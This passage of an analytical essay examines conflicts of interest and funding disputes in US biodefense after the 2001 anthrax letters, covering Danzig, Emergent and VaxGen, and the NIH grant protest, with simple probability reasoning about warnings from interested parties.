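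Early in 2002 Danzig, by then a Pentagon consultant, began holding invitation-only seminars on biological attack for senior officials. Human Genome Sciences announced its drug in March 2003, and in May its chief executive told Congress that the company needed a government commitment to go further. In *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, published in August, Danzig urged the government to give "great priority" to a new anthrax treatment that could help if a strain resisted antibiotics. He wanted it produced "as soon as possible" and thought even a small, expensive stock would deter an attack.

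Danzig wrote that terrorists would find it "quite easy" to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain. The anthrax in the letters had not been resistant to common antibiotics, and as of 2013 American intelligence agencies had never established that any country or group had made a weapon with resistant anthrax. Paul Keim, an anthrax geneticist at Northern Arizona University, told Willman that the task was "beyond the capability of a high school student or even someone with graduate training." Keim added that, in his own research, making the germ resistant typically left it much less dangerous.

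Danzig had conceded part of this in an endnote, writing that resistance might weaken the germ and that a terrorist would have trouble finding out whether it had. This is a serious qualification, because a strain that survives antibiotics but no longer kills is not much of a threat. Readers who skipped the notes would have seen only the claim that resistance was easy to produce.

The government could buy raxi with BioShield money only after a material threat determination. Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued one for anthrax in 2004 on the advice of a senior department official, John Vitko, and his staff. Vitko often consulted Danzig and told Willman that he had "paid attention to" the 2003 report. In 2006 the health department completed a $174 million order for 20,000 doses of raxi. That year Ridge's successor also added drug-resistant anthrax to the list of threats, a finding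 that Vitko said was "more forward-looking" and concerned how the threat might evolve. The Obama administration ordered another 45,000 doses for $160 million.

Raxi was the first product Human Genome Sciences had sold, and as of 2013 the American government was its only customer. William Haseltine, the company's founding president, said the theoretical threat of engineered anthrax had been a key factor in the sale. He said the government had "an empty box" for resistant anthrax, and the company was able to fill it. None of the drug's animal tests had used a resistant strain.

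Danzig earned at least $1,054,255 from the company in fees, stock and options over eleven years on its board, or about $96,000 a year. He also bought $45,955 worth of shares in May 2002, and he says he made no profit on them.

Danzig disclosed in the forty-first endnote of the 2003 report that he was a director of Human Genome Sciences and had encouraged it to develop an anthrax antitoxin. He denied that money had influenced his opinion but left readers to "make their own determination." He added that other companies could supply an antitoxin and that he was not saying which would be best. The note did not mention his shares or his pay. Willman found seven papers on bioterrorism that Danzig had written since 2001, and only the 2003 report disclosed the tie.

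Many of the officials Danzig advised did not know about his directorship. Vitko, who had served with him for seven years on a panel that assessed the country's biodefense needs, was surprised to hear of it from a reporter. Russell, who had attended the seminars, called it "a horrible conflict of interest." Five other current and former officials had not known either. One former Bush administration official said that Danzig had told him about it at their first meeting.

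Danzig answered that he had acted properly. He said he had listed the directorship on the confidential forms that government advisers file every year and had never lobbied for raxi. He thought any comment he made should be on policy in general and "not as a particular procurement." He told Willman that he would have mentioned the position to officials if he had thought it might lead them to discount his views.

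His last point is the weakest, because someone with an interest cannot easily judge whether other people would discount his advice because of it. A confidential form also doesn't help the officials in a seminar, because they never see it. Policy was also hard to separate from procurement here, since very few companies were making the kind of drug he recommended. In his favor, the government did buy a similar antitoxin from a Canadian company, as he had said it could.

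Soon after the article appeared, Claire McCaskill, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on federal contracting, asked the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to review the purchases. Federal law bars consultants who serve on a company's board from advising on matters in which that company has a financial interest. McCaskill feared that Danzig "may have improperly influenced" the government's view of its needs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senator seeks review of government purchase of anthrax drug*. Danzig replied that he had "repeatedly and appropriately disclosed" his position. Neither department appears to have published the outcome of a review, and there is no known finding that he broke any rule.

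### Emergent BioSolutions and VaxGen

Unlike Alibek and Danzig, whom officials consulted as experts on the danger, Emergent BioSolutions was a supplier, and officials knew what it wanted to sell them. In 1998 it had acquired BioThrax, the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. According to prosecutors, the vaccine's troubles gave Bruce Ivins his motive.

BioThrax required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. The government wanted a modern vaccine that would need no more than three doses. In November 2004 the health department gave VaxGen, a small California company, an $877 million contract, the first under BioShield, for 75 million doses. That was enough for 25 million people, a number officials had chosen to prepare for simultaneous attacks on New York, Los Angeles and Washington. VaxGen would receive no money until it began delivering.

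Emergent saw the contract as a threat to its existence. *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007), CIDRAP News' account of another Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Emergent paid 52 lobbyists $5.29 million between 2004 and June 2007. They included Jerome Hauer, who had run emergency preparedness at the health department, and two former policy aides to Vice President Cheney. The lobbyists warned that civilians were in danger without a stockpile and that VaxGen had not shown it could supply one. They also said Emergent might stop making its vaccine unless the government bought some for civilians. Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine* quotes the Los Angeles Times as saying that Emergent and its allies in Congress "ridiculed VaxGen" and attacked the competence or motives of VaxGen's supporters.

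One of the company's supporters in Congress was Mike Rogers, whose district included BioPort, the Emergent business that made the vaccine. By May 2006 he had contacted the health department six times about a further order. His spokeswoman told *Government Executive* ("Biodefense Showdown," 2006) that he was not telling officials to buy from his constituents and objected only to relying on "a single source" for any vaccine.

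In the spring of 2005 VaxGen discovered that an ingredient meant to strengthen its anthrax vaccine was weakening it. Noreen Hynes, who ran the office in charge of BioShield drugs and vaccines, asked permission to pay the company part of its money early, which the law allowed. Officials "at the highest level" refused, she told the Los Angeles Times. The Department of Health and Human Services ordered 10 million doses from Emergent in 2005 and 2006. Regulators then refused to let VaxGen begin a clinical trial because they doubted the vaccine's stability, and the department canceled the contract the day after the deadline for starting the trial, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). Nine months later Emergent won a $400 million order for 18.75 million more doses. In 2008 VaxGen sold its vaccine to Emergent, CIDRAP News reported.

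People close to these events disagree about what the lobbying did. Russell supported the VaxGen contract while in government and did not work for either company afterward. He called the cancellation a political decision and a "dramatic failure," and thought VaxGen would probably have fixed the vaccine with a little more time. A health department spokesman blamed VaxGen's "poor performance." Kimberly Root, a spokeswoman for Emergent, said its lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest," because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians.

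The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had investigated the failure shortly before the newspaper did. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) named three main causes, and lobbying was not one of them. First, the health department awarded the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage, and set a timetable that would have been unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. Officials were 80 to 90 percent confident that VaxGen would succeed, based only on their own impressions. Second, VaxGen accepted the terms knowing that its chances were limited. Third, regulators had not yet settled what evidence they would require before anyone could use the vaccine in an emergency. VaxGen lost about $175 million of its own money, but the Federation of American Scientists also thought the company had only itself to blame for signing.

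GAO's findings explain why VaxGen was likely to miss its deadlines, and the newspaper's reporting helps explain why so few officials were willing to give it more time. The lobbying did not ruin VaxGen's formula, but it may well have deprived the company of the patience and early payment it needed. Emergent spent $5.29 million on the lobbying, about 1.3 percent of the $400 million order that followed.

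With its rival gone, Emergent became the stockpile's only supplier of anthrax vaccine, the outcome Rogers had said he opposed. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) wrote to the company in April 2021 that it had raised the vaccine's price by 800 percent since 1998, and that as a result the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget through most of the preceding decade. The New York Times had published an investigation of these sales the month before, and other outlets differed in how they summarized its finding. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) gave the share as almost half, while *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gave it as more than half. The budget was about half a billion dollars a year, so by either figure the vaccine cost about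 $250 million annually, and Emergent took in more every two years than Human Genome Sciences ever received for raxi.

Both products expired after about three years in storage, so the government had to buy them again to keep the same protection. GAO warned in 2007 that more than $100 million worth of BioThrax could expire unused each year. To keep selling such a product, a company needs officials to keep believing in the threat.

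Robert Kadlec, a former White House adviser on bioterrorism, worked as a consultant for Emergent until 2015 and took charge of the health department's preparedness office in 2017. According to The Hill's *House Democrats launch investigation into J&J contractor Emergent*, the Washington Post reported that Emergent lobbied the Trump administration to put the stockpile under his control.

The White House responded to the New York Times investigation by announcing an audit of the stockpile, and President Biden canceled a visit to an Emergent plant. In May 2021 the company's chairman and its chief executive testified before the House subcommittee, which was also investigating Emergent's manufacture of Covid-19 vaccines. A spokesman said beforehand that they looked forward to "clarifying misconceptions," according to *Emergent BioSolutions' congressional testimony* in Becker's Hospital Review.

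Emergent still sells to the government and still warns of biological attacks. *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts* (Baker, 2026) reported a contract of about $54 million with the health department in March 2026, and the company has announced a BioThrax order worth up to $21.5 million for the armed forces. In July, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) described outbreaks and the deliberate use of germs as "increasingly credible risks," and cited a Ukrainian military report that Russian forces had left carcasses infected with anthrax near water supplies. The company's web page *Protecting People* promotes a survey in which 73 percent of American "policy opinion leaders" thought a biological attack would be easier to carry out than a nuclear one. Many skeptics would probably agree, because a nuclear attack is so difficult. The survey measures what influential people believe after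 more than two decades of warnings, which is a poor guide to how difficult a biological attack would be.

### Five tests of an interested warning

These cases show that people and firms with money at stake helped shape what the government feared and what it bought. They cannot show how common this was, because reporters tend to investigate the people who made the most money. They also do not settle whether the warnings were wrong. Five questions help in judging that, though some are more useful for assessing the speaker's honesty than the danger.

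One test is whether an adviser gave the same advice before having a financial stake in it, since money cannot have prompted advice given when there was nothing to gain. Danzig's warnings about the general danger pass this test because he was already making them in 1996. His support for an antitoxin does not. In 1996 he asked for more work on antibiotics, and he began to press for an alternative to them only after he had joined the board of a company that was developing one. The anthrax letters were sent in the intervening years and could have given him an honest reason to change his mind, so the timing is a reason to check the recommendation but does not prove a motive.

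The most useful of the five questions is whether the warning went beyond the evidence, because it tests the claim itself and a listener can ask it without knowing anything about the speaker's finances. Officials who checked Alibek's account of Soviet anthrax production found it credible, but the search did not bear out his certainty about Iraq. Danzig's "quite easy" went beyond what anthrax specialists believed and fit poorly with his own endnote.

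Disclosing an interest lets listeners know to seek a second opinion, though it has little to do with whether a warning is true. Danzig openly disclosed his tie in an endnote, but most of the officials Willman asked had never learned of it. Emergent's interest, by contrast, was obvious to anyone who met with its lobbyists.

Agreement from people with nothing to gain is valuable only if they reached their view independently. Russell said that Danzig's seminars "created a consensus in the thinking about the threat." An official who attended one and later agreed with Danzig was repeating his opinion, so a count of worried officials would have included Danzig's opinion several times. The same applies to smallpox if Monath was right that Alibek drove the concern. When asked where his worry about resistant anthrax came from, Danzig cited people with more technical skill than he had, including Kadlec,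 who was then at the White House and whose work for Emergent ended only in 2015. Russell is a more independent source because he doubted Alibek's stories about smallpox and condemned Danzig's conflict of interest, even though he believed in the threat and helped build the defenses. He is less independent on VaxGen, whose contract he had backed.

People who give a warning against their own interests probably believe it. Alibek gave up his country and his career when he defected, although he may also have hoped for a better life. Danzig risked his own money when he bought shares, but the purchase shows confidence in the company and gave him another reason to want its drug to sell. Emergent's spending on lobbyists was an investment, so it doesn't show that the company believed the warnings.

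| Test | Alibek | Danzig | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the warning come before the stake? | Yes on the Soviet program; no on many later claims | Yes on the general danger; no on the antitoxin | No |
| Did it stay within the evidence? | Largely on Soviet anthrax; no on Iraq | No on how easily terrorists could make a resistant strain | Yes on VaxGen's weaknesses; unproven on the need for so much vaccine |
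| Did listeners know about the stake? | His businesses were public | Most officials asked did not | Yes |
| Did independent people agree? | Russell did on Soviet anthrax, but not on altered smallpox | Others had long warned of the general danger; Keim rejected the claim of ease | GAO did on VaxGen's weaknesses |
| Did the warner bear a cost? | Yes in defecting; little sign of one later | Little sign of one | No |

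Most of the columns are mixed because each of the three made several claims, some much better than others. Judging Alibek as a whole would mean either rejecting the best early source on the Soviet program or accepting his claims about Iraq.

Emergent's attack on VaxGen is the clearest example of a true warning from a company that stood to gain by giving it. Emergent already had its stake when it warned that its rival could not deliver, and it lost nothing by saying so. GAO, which had no commercial interest, found that VaxGen had taken on a contract it was unlikely to fulfill. Emergent's stake had given it a reason to look hard for VaxGen's faults.

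A little arithmetic shows how far a stake should lower a listener's confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener starts out thinking a danger is as likely to be serious as not. An independent expert would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were serious and 20 percent of the time if it were not. An expert who sells the remedy would warn 98 percent of the time if it were serious and 80 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance that the danger is serious at:

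Independent expert: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%

Expert with a stake: 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

The seller's warning raises the listener's estimate only from 50 to 55 percent, because the seller would probably have given it anyway. Someone who believed a warning and then learns that its source had a stake in it should go most of the way back to their earlier estimate and look for other evidence. It would be a mistake to go below that estimate and treat the stake as a sign that the danger was invented.

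With the same numbers, reassurance from an expert with a financial stake is more informative than reassurance from an independent one. It would lower the chance of serious danger to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 percent, compared with 20 percent if the expert were independent. Alibek's company was working on smallpox treatments when he said that his own program had been unable to make the kind of smallpox weapon imagined in exercises such as Atlantic Storm. He is therefore more credible on that point than on Iraq.

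## Whether biodefense money displaced other microbiology

In early 2005, a group of 758 academic microbiologists signed a protest against the way NIH was spending biodefense money, even though they could apply for the new grants and so had more to gain from the boom than most people. They said that research on anthrax, plague and other possible weapons was drawing money and scientists away from the germs that commonly make people ill, and from basic research on bacteria.

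### The open letter

Richard Ebright, the Rutgers microbiologist who had criticized Dark Winter, organized the protest. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in the March 4 issue of *Science*, Altman, Bassler and colleagues told the NIH director that the new priorities were a "misdirection" and a crisis for microbiology. According to Ross (2007), in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities*, the signers came from a group of 1,143 scientists whom NIH funded to study bacteria and fungi. About two-thirds of the group signed. Ebright described the letter as a no-confidence vote.

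Ebright took his figures from NIH's public database of funded projects. He compared grants awarded in fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005, and sorted them by the microbes studied. Model microbes are well-understood species, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli*, that biologists use to learn how bacteria function in general. The last column below is calculated from his totals.

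| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The published percentages follow directly from the raw totals, so Ebright had not corrected for the shorter second period. It lasted four years and four months, against five years for the first. For model microbes the correction is:

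490 ÷ 5 = 98 grants a year

289 ÷ 4.33 ≈ 67 grants a year, a fall of 32 percent

This assumes that NIH awards grants evenly through the year. The correction makes the declines smaller, but even if NIH had awarded no grants in the last four months, the yearly rates would still have fallen by 26 percent for model microbes and 9 percent for other disease-causing ones.

The signers also objected on scientific grounds. Stanley Falkow, a leading researcher on how bacteria cause disease, argued that basic discoveries are much harder to make in the likely weapons than in model microbes, which biologists had spent fifty years learning to manipulate. In a statement quoted in Mike the Mad Biologist's *Microbiologists Overwhelmingly Oppose Bioterrorism Funding* (2006), he said that without those discoveries scientists could not find the vaccines and treatments Congress wanted. If he was right, the new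 funding priorities also hurt biodefense.

### NIAID's reply

NIAID replied on March 17 that the biodefense money was new and had taken nothing from other research. Its non-biodefense budget had risen 52 percent, from $1,744 million in 2000 to $2,646 million in 2005, about as fast as non-biodefense spending across NIH, which rose 50 percent. This is good evidence that NIAID did not pay for biodefense by cutting the rest of its budget. But NIAID also funds work on AIDS, malaria and the immune system, so its non-biodefense total could have risen by half even if spending on basic bacteriology fell.

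NIAID also objected to how Ebright had counted grants. He had looked at grants from only four of the panels of scientists that review applications, while the number of panels reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30, so a decline in those four could mean that applications had gone to other panels. Searching the database for disease names is also unreliable, because "plague" appears in the summaries of many projects that do not study the plague bacterium. Such false matches could have inflated the fifteenfold rise, especially if applicants had begun mentioning bioweapons to attract money, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

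The two sides also meant different things by biodefense. NIAID's list of priority organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis. The open letter's appendix named tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis as diseases of high public-health importance, and biodefense money was paying for some research on all three. Between 2000 and 2004, tuberculosis funding rose 105 percent and malaria funding 40 percent, while NIAID's whole non-biodefense budget rose 46 percent. NIAID reported a 560 percent rise for shigella, but without the dollar amounts it is unclear whether that was a large investment or a small one that had started near zero.

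NIAID's own count of research project grants gives the critics more support than its budget does.

| NIAID research project grants | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 (estimate) | Change, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense | 82 | 491 | 887 | +805 |
| All other subjects | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 | +112 |
| Total | 3,250 | 3,969 | 4,167 | +917 |

Biodefense accounted for 805 of the 917 grants added in those five years, or 88 percent. The number of other grants peaked in 2003 and fell by 198 over the next two years, while the number of biodefense grants rose by 396. NIAID blamed the decline on rising costs and a flattening budget. Funding rose by almost the same amount for both groups, $463 million for biodefense grants and $460 million for the others. The average grant outside biodefense grew from about $367,000 to $495,000, so most of the extra money there went into larger grants.

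These counts also change slowly because they include grants from earlier years that NIAID was still paying. In 2004, NIAID made 845 non-biodefense awards but had 3,376 such grants in total, so a sharp drop in new awards could take years to show fully in the counts.

NIAID was therefore right that its spending on other research had grown, and Ebright was right that most of the additional grants were for biodefense. Neither set of figures establishes what happened to basic bacteriology. Miller (2005) put the two sides' data together in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, written for *The Scientist*, and found "certainly not a clear picture."

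### NIH's own scientists and the meeting in May

On the day of NIAID's reply, 77 scientists from NIH's own laboratories sent Zerhouni another protest, organized by Michael Yarmolinsky of the National Cancer Institute. They agreed that NIH was neglecting basic science but, according to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, avoided blaming biodefense. Their support is useful to the critics because NIH funds its own laboratories separately, so these scientists were not competing for the outside grants that Ebright had counted. But it supports only the complaint about basic research, not his explanation for it.

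Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers of both letters. NIH's *Biodefense Microbiology Meeting* (2005), the web page for a meeting on May 3, links to the grant data the agency released for it. NIH's slides (2005) give the number of awards made through the four panels Ebright had used and through temporary special panels attached to them. The figures below combine the four panels.

| Fiscal year | Regular panels | Special panels | All awards |
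|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 222 | 54 | 276 |
| 2001 | 228 | 27 | 255 |
| 2002 | 225 | 39 | 264 |
| 2003 | 144 | 197 | 341 |
| 2004 | 119 | 123 | 242 |

Awards through the regular panels fell by 46 percent between 2000 and 2004, but awards through the special panels more than doubled, so the total fell by only 12 percent. Much of the work had moved from the regular panels to the special ones. In 2003 the regular bacteriology and mycology panels reviewed 187 fewer applications than the year before, while their special panels reviewed 299 more.

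Ebright's totals are very close to those for the regular panels alone. He counted 289 grants on model microbes through January 2005, while the two regular panels for microbial physiology and genetics made 273 awards in the four full years. He counted 457 grants on other disease-causing microbes, while the regular bacteriology and mycology panels made 443. He may have left out the special panels, in which case the declines he reported partly reflect a change in where NIH sent applications. Or he may have included them but excluded most of their grants as biodefense.

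If none of the special panels' awards were for biodefense, ordinary grants fell by 12 percent between 2000 and 2004. If all of the panels' 2004 awards were for biodefense and none of their 2000 awards were, ordinary grants fell by 57 percent. The slides do not divide the special panels' awards by subject, so the true figure could be anywhere between these.

The slides weaken the idea that biodefense took money directly from research on model microbes. NIAID received nearly all the biodefense money, but another part of NIH, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), made about 71 percent of the awards through the physiology and genetics panels. Across all four panels, NIAID made almost as many awards in 2004 (154) as in 2000 (158), although some of the 154 were probably for biodefense. NIGMS made 87 awards in both 2002 and 2003 but only 71 in 2004, after several years of rapid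 growth in NIH's budget had ended. In the slides, NIH acknowledged that it was funding fewer grants in bacterial research and blamed the end of that growth, which fits the NIGMS record better than diversion does.

The signers also complained that biodefense was weakening peer review, as The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reported. They wanted the same panels to judge biodefense and basic research by a single standard. NIAID said that the center handling ordinary applications had no biodefense panels and reviewed everything together. But NIH listed "Bacterial Biodefense Agents" among the nine groups that had replaced the old panels in fiscal 2005. NIAID also reserved money for special biodefense programs and reviewed those applications itself, so at least some biodefense grants did not compete directly with basic research.

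Zerhouni's staff had ended their slides by asking what gaps and opportunities remained in bacteriology. NIH and the American Society for Microbiology held a workshop that year, recorded in NIGMS's *ASM-NIH Workshop on Basic Research in Bacteriology* (2005). Ross reports that more than 50 of the society's members attended a meeting at NIH, probably this one, and identified "missed opportunities" in basic microbiology. Two years after the letter, Ebright said no substantive change in policy or funding appeared to have followed.

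### The anthrax vaccine bill of 2003

NIAID's claim that biodefense had diverted nothing was not quite true. In 2003 the White House budget office told NIAID to pay for advanced development of a new anthrax vaccine and obtain 25 million doses. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, had arranged for an extra $250 million to cover it. But Congress objected to NIH buying medicines and removed the money, while NIAID still had to do the work. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) quotes Fauci as saying this left him with "an unfunded mandate."

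He spread the cost, by then $233 million, over two years. Half of the first year's share came from biodefense and half from AIDS and other research, and the second year's was to come entirely from biodefense. To find the money, NIAID shortened grants by six months, so a five-year project received four and a half years of funding. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher at the University of Massachusetts, said this affected almost everyone with a NIAID grant.

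The first year's share was $145 million, according to Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars*. Other research therefore lost about $72 million, or 3 percent of NIAID's non-biodefense budget for 2003. That budget would still have grown by at least 10 percent that year, so the transfer only slowed its growth. Physicians' groups protested, and The Scientist's *Vaccine deal turnaround* reported that Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, the senators who led the subcommittee on NIH's budget, were also upset.

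The episode is the clearest case of money being diverted from ordinary research to biodefense. It was much smaller than the shift Ebright described, and it happened because officials wanted NIAID to obtain a vaccine, a job that Project BioShield took over the next year.

### What Congress would otherwise have done

Whether biodefense displaced other science depends on what would have happened to the $1.5 billion a year if NIH had not spent it on biodefense, which even perfect grant counts could not show. Fauci said that if NIH had refused the money, other departments would have spent it on biodefense anyway, without NIH scientists or the usual grant review (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). If he was right, other microbiology lost nothing and gained whatever research on tuberculosis and food poisoning the biodefense money paid for.

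The timing supports him, because the money came after the anthrax letters and had a stated purpose. But the 2003 budget was also the last step in a five-year plan to double NIH's funding. Treatment Action Group's *To Double or Not to Double* (2002), from an organization that campaigns for AIDS research, reports that the president requested a $3.9 billion increase for NIH that year, about 38 percent of it for biodefense. Without the biodefense money, NIH's budget would have risen by about 10 percent instead of 16.7 percent. If politicians were determined to reach the doubled total regardless of what it funded, biodefense took money that other research would have received. If they cared about the attacks and not the total, they would have given NIH less money had there been no biodefense to fund.

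A rough calculation limits how much ordinary infectious disease research could have lost. NIAID's non-biodefense work made up about 10 percent of NIH's non-biodefense spending in 2003. Suppose that Congress would have given NIH the whole $1.5 billion anyway and that NIH would have divided it in the usual proportions:

$1.5 billion × 0.10 = $150 million a year

That is about 6 percent of what NIAID was already spending on those subjects, and basic bacteriology would have received only part of it. Most of the loss would have fallen on research into cancer, heart disease and everything else NIH studies. The microbiologists would have lost more only if Congress had favored infectious disease over other subjects even without a bioterrorist threat.

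### Researchers and papers

Even if NIH cut nobody's grant to fund biodefense, the new money could still draw researchers away from other microbiology, since a bacteriologist who takes up anthrax has less time for whatever she studied before. Rona Hirschberg, a program officer at NIAID, said of one set of grants that "we wanted to encourage people to move into the field of biodefense research," according to The Scientist's *New biodefense research grants allocated*. Applicants for those grants needed less preliminary data than usual, which made it easier to enter a field where they had no earlier results.

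NIAID replied that researchers who changed subjects were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza researchers had switched to SARS, a new respiratory disease, without harming influenza research. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins, expected many of the newcomers to contribute little but thought the money would also draw good people into the field. Neither response shows that the work researchers left was less valuable than the work they took up.

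In 2004 NIAID funded 316 biodefense applications, a success rate of 25.9 percent, and 845 others, a rate of 23.5 percent. These figures imply that the biodefense money attracted about 1,220 applications, compared with about 3,600 for other research. By then, biodefense grants were only slightly easier to win than others. NIAID did not report how many biodefense applicants had previously studied other microbes.

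Later studies counted papers. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* found that publications rose markedly after 2000, with the United States producing the most. Dias and colleagues compared all research on anthrax and Ebola with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not covered by the strict security rules introduced for dangerous organisms. According to the summary in *Pathogen Security*, publications on anthrax and Ebola increased markedly after 2002, but funding rose even faster.

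| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (comparison) | 26 | 17 |

The fall for *Klebsiella* suggests that research was becoming more expensive generally, but the fall for anthrax was much steeper. If a million dollars moved from *Klebsiella* to anthrax after 2002, about 14 fewer papers were published as a result. That comparison is crude, because a vaccine project may produce few papers and still be worth funding, and new laboratories take time to publish. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft. They measured where papers and money went, not what the researchers would otherwise have studied, so their results do not prove displacement.

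### What the critics stood to gain

The signers had a stake in the matter, since all of them had served on the affected panels or received grants through them. Carol Gross, a signer who studied *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, told the university that she was still winning grants but that many excellent colleagues were not, and that young scientists were finding it very hard to get started. The harm she described was real, but her field would also benefit if NIH agreed with her.

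The critics' stake was obvious to readers, and they used a public database, so NIAID could check their work. It found that comparing unequal periods had made the declines look larger than they were. NIAID was also defending its own program, and it favored measures that made the growth of other research look healthy, such as total budgets and all active grants. Its report that the number of non-biodefense grants fell is especially credible because it weakened NIAID's own case.

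The Washington Post sided with NIAID in an editorial and accused the microbiologists of failing to understand what security officials had said about al-Qaeda. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) reprints two replies. Alan Pearson, who had reviewed Leitenberg's book, wrote that intelligence officials had recently become less alarming. David Fidler accepted that bioterrorism was a security threat but shared Leitenberg's concern about a "biosecurity industry" that depended on alarm.

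The microbiologists' demands were consistent with both scientific conviction and self-interest. They asked NIH to start new programs in basic microbiology and to widen its definition of biodefense to include such research. They did not ask Congress to take back the biodefense money. If Falkow was right about model microbes, the wider definition would have produced better defenses. It would also have let many of the signers compete for biodefense money without changing what they studied.

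## What the spending bought and what it cost

The dispute over grants was about where the research money went. Twenty-five years after the anthrax letters, the program also has results to examine, though the absence of a mass attack is a poor measure of its success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a mass attack would be 1 percent a year without the program, and that the program cuts it in half. The chance of 25 years without an attack is then:

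Without the program: 0.99^25 ≈ 78%

With the program: 0.995^25 ≈ 88%

In this example the program halved the danger, but twenty-five quiet years were likely with or without it, so they are almost no evidence of whether it worked. They also don't prove that the danger was negligible. Leonard Cole, in his review for the Combating Terrorism Center, pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few people think that makes the threat trivial. His comparison is imperfect because thousands of nuclear warheads exist, while no terrorist group is known to have a biological weapon capable of mass killing.

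Other results are easier to check, such as whether a vaccine protects people, whether a detector's alarms are true, and whether a factory delivers usable doses. Natural outbreaks have also tested several of the products and agencies that the money paid for.

Preparedness as a whole is harder to measure. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, Al Mauroni (2026) recalls that when he worked at the Pentagon in 2001, the FBI had no real ability to trace a germ to its source, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no emergency operations center, and the Environmental Protection Agency had no procedures for cleaning a contaminated public building. He thinks that the country may be better prepared now, but that it isn't clear by how much.

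### Vaccines and drugs

In October 2002 Anthony Fauci promised that, with its new money, NIAID would produce a vaccine, a treatment and a supporting drug within ten years for each of about two dozen diseases that an attacker might use. According to Scientific American, many experts thought this unrealistic, and six years later no company was making any of those products commercially. An anonymous scientist told the magazine that the Bush administration had demanded the goal, and that Fauci had accepted it to keep the work from going to the Defense or Homeland Security departments. If so, competition for biodefense money could lead to exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated warnings.

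Michael Kurilla, a NIAID research director, replied in 2008 that the country was "much better off" for the spending. He pointed to two products in late development, a new anthrax vaccine from Emergent and a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. Regulators approved the smallpox vaccine in 2019 but did not approve an improved Emergent anthrax vaccine until 2023.

The smallpox vaccine turned out to be one of the program's best investments because it also protects against mpox, a related but usually milder disease that spread around the world in 2022, mainly among men who have sex with men. The United States gave more than a million doses. Later studies estimated that two doses reduced the risk of illness by 66 to 89 percent, and one dose by 36 to 75 percent. The government had spent more than $1 billion on the vaccine because it feared a smallpox attack, and probably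 no one would have spent that much on mpox before the outbreak.

Officials nearly wasted this advantage. When the outbreak reached the United States in May 2022, the stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses. The New York Times reported that some 20 million older doses had expired and not been replaced. The government owned more vaccine in bulk in Denmark but was slow to have it bottled. In August, regulators let clinics inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin to stretch the supply. Cases were soon falling, but vaccination was not the only reason, since many people at risk had changed their behavior or gained immunity from infection.

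Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug that the government had stockpiled for smallpox, did worse. Regulators approved it in 2018 based on tests in infected animals and safety tests in healthy people. During the mpox outbreak, doctors gave it to thousands of patients under special access rules, and many believed it helped. In August 2024, NIAID announced that the drug had not healed sores faster than a placebo in a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About 1.7 percent of patients died, whether or not they received the drug. That was well below the country's usual rate, probably because of good hospital care. An international trial in patients with the milder strain stopped enrolling that December, after an early analysis found that the drug neither healed sores faster than a placebo nor reduced pain.

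The mpox trials give a government relying on tecovirimat for smallpox less reason for confidence than it had in 2018, because mpox was the closest test in people that the drug is likely to get. The trials do not prove that it would fail against smallpox, since the test animals generally received it soon after infection, while the patients in the trials were already ill.

Spending on Ebola, which was on NIAID's list of possible weapons, produced better results. In a trial during the Congolese outbreak of 2018 to 2020, about half the patients who received an older antibody treatment died, compared with about 35 percent of those who received either of two newer ones. American biodefense agencies had helped develop both newer treatments. Doctors also use the stockpile's botulism antitoxin to treat botulism from contaminated food. The anthrax products, which for years took up much of the stockpile's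 budget, have had no comparable test.

### Covid-19 and the argument for a double benefit

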